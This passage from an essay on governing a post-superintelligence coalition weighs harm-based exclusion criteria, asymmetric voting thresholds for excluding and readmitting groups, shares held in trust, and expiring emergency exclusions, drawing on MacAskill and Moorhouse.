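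So it makes sense to begin with limits on what anyone may do, such as bans on torture and slavery, and to take away votes or resources only from groups that break those limits or are clearly preparing to. These limits will not settle every case. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that designers could create digital minds that happily serve, so that nobody complains. Some people would call this slavery, while others would see no victim. Even with a fixed ban on cruelty, someone must still decide what counts as cruel, and that category could widen without any change to the ban's wording.

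A fixed criterion is still the best protection against a growing list of exclusions, provided that it is based on harm and not on how far someone is from the average of those who remain. Reviewers could test themselves by judging old cases again. If they condemned something that earlier reviewers had allowed, they would have to explain what they had learned since, which would at least make the change visible.

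Review is necessary because the criterion may be wrong, but every review is also a chance to exclude someone else. The coalition could reduce this risk by making it easier to readmit a group than to exclude one. For example, readmission might take a simple majority, while exclusion could require four-fifths of all the original members, including those already excluded. In the vote on system 8, the six supporters would then remain six out of ten, short of the eight needed. The drawback is that cruel groups might protect one another, so the limits on conduct would have to apply to them whether or not the vote succeeded.

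A right of return would help an excluded group only if its share still existed. The coalition could hold that share in trust instead of dividing it, which would also remove the temptation to exclude a group in order to take its share. Benedict gave his monks a right of return, but if return depends on repentance, the judges can always call the repentance insincere, as Hutchinson's did. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence could make contracts impossible to break. If so, a group could return by binding itself not to harm anyone, whatever it still believed. It should get back no more than its original share, or others might adopt vile values in the hope of a reward for giving them up.

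If new dangers appeared that the original criterion did not cover, the coalition could allow emergency exclusions that expire after a fixed time unless a vote renews them. A determined majority could renew them forever, but it would have to keep giving its reasons, and each vote would give the excluded group another chance to find allies.
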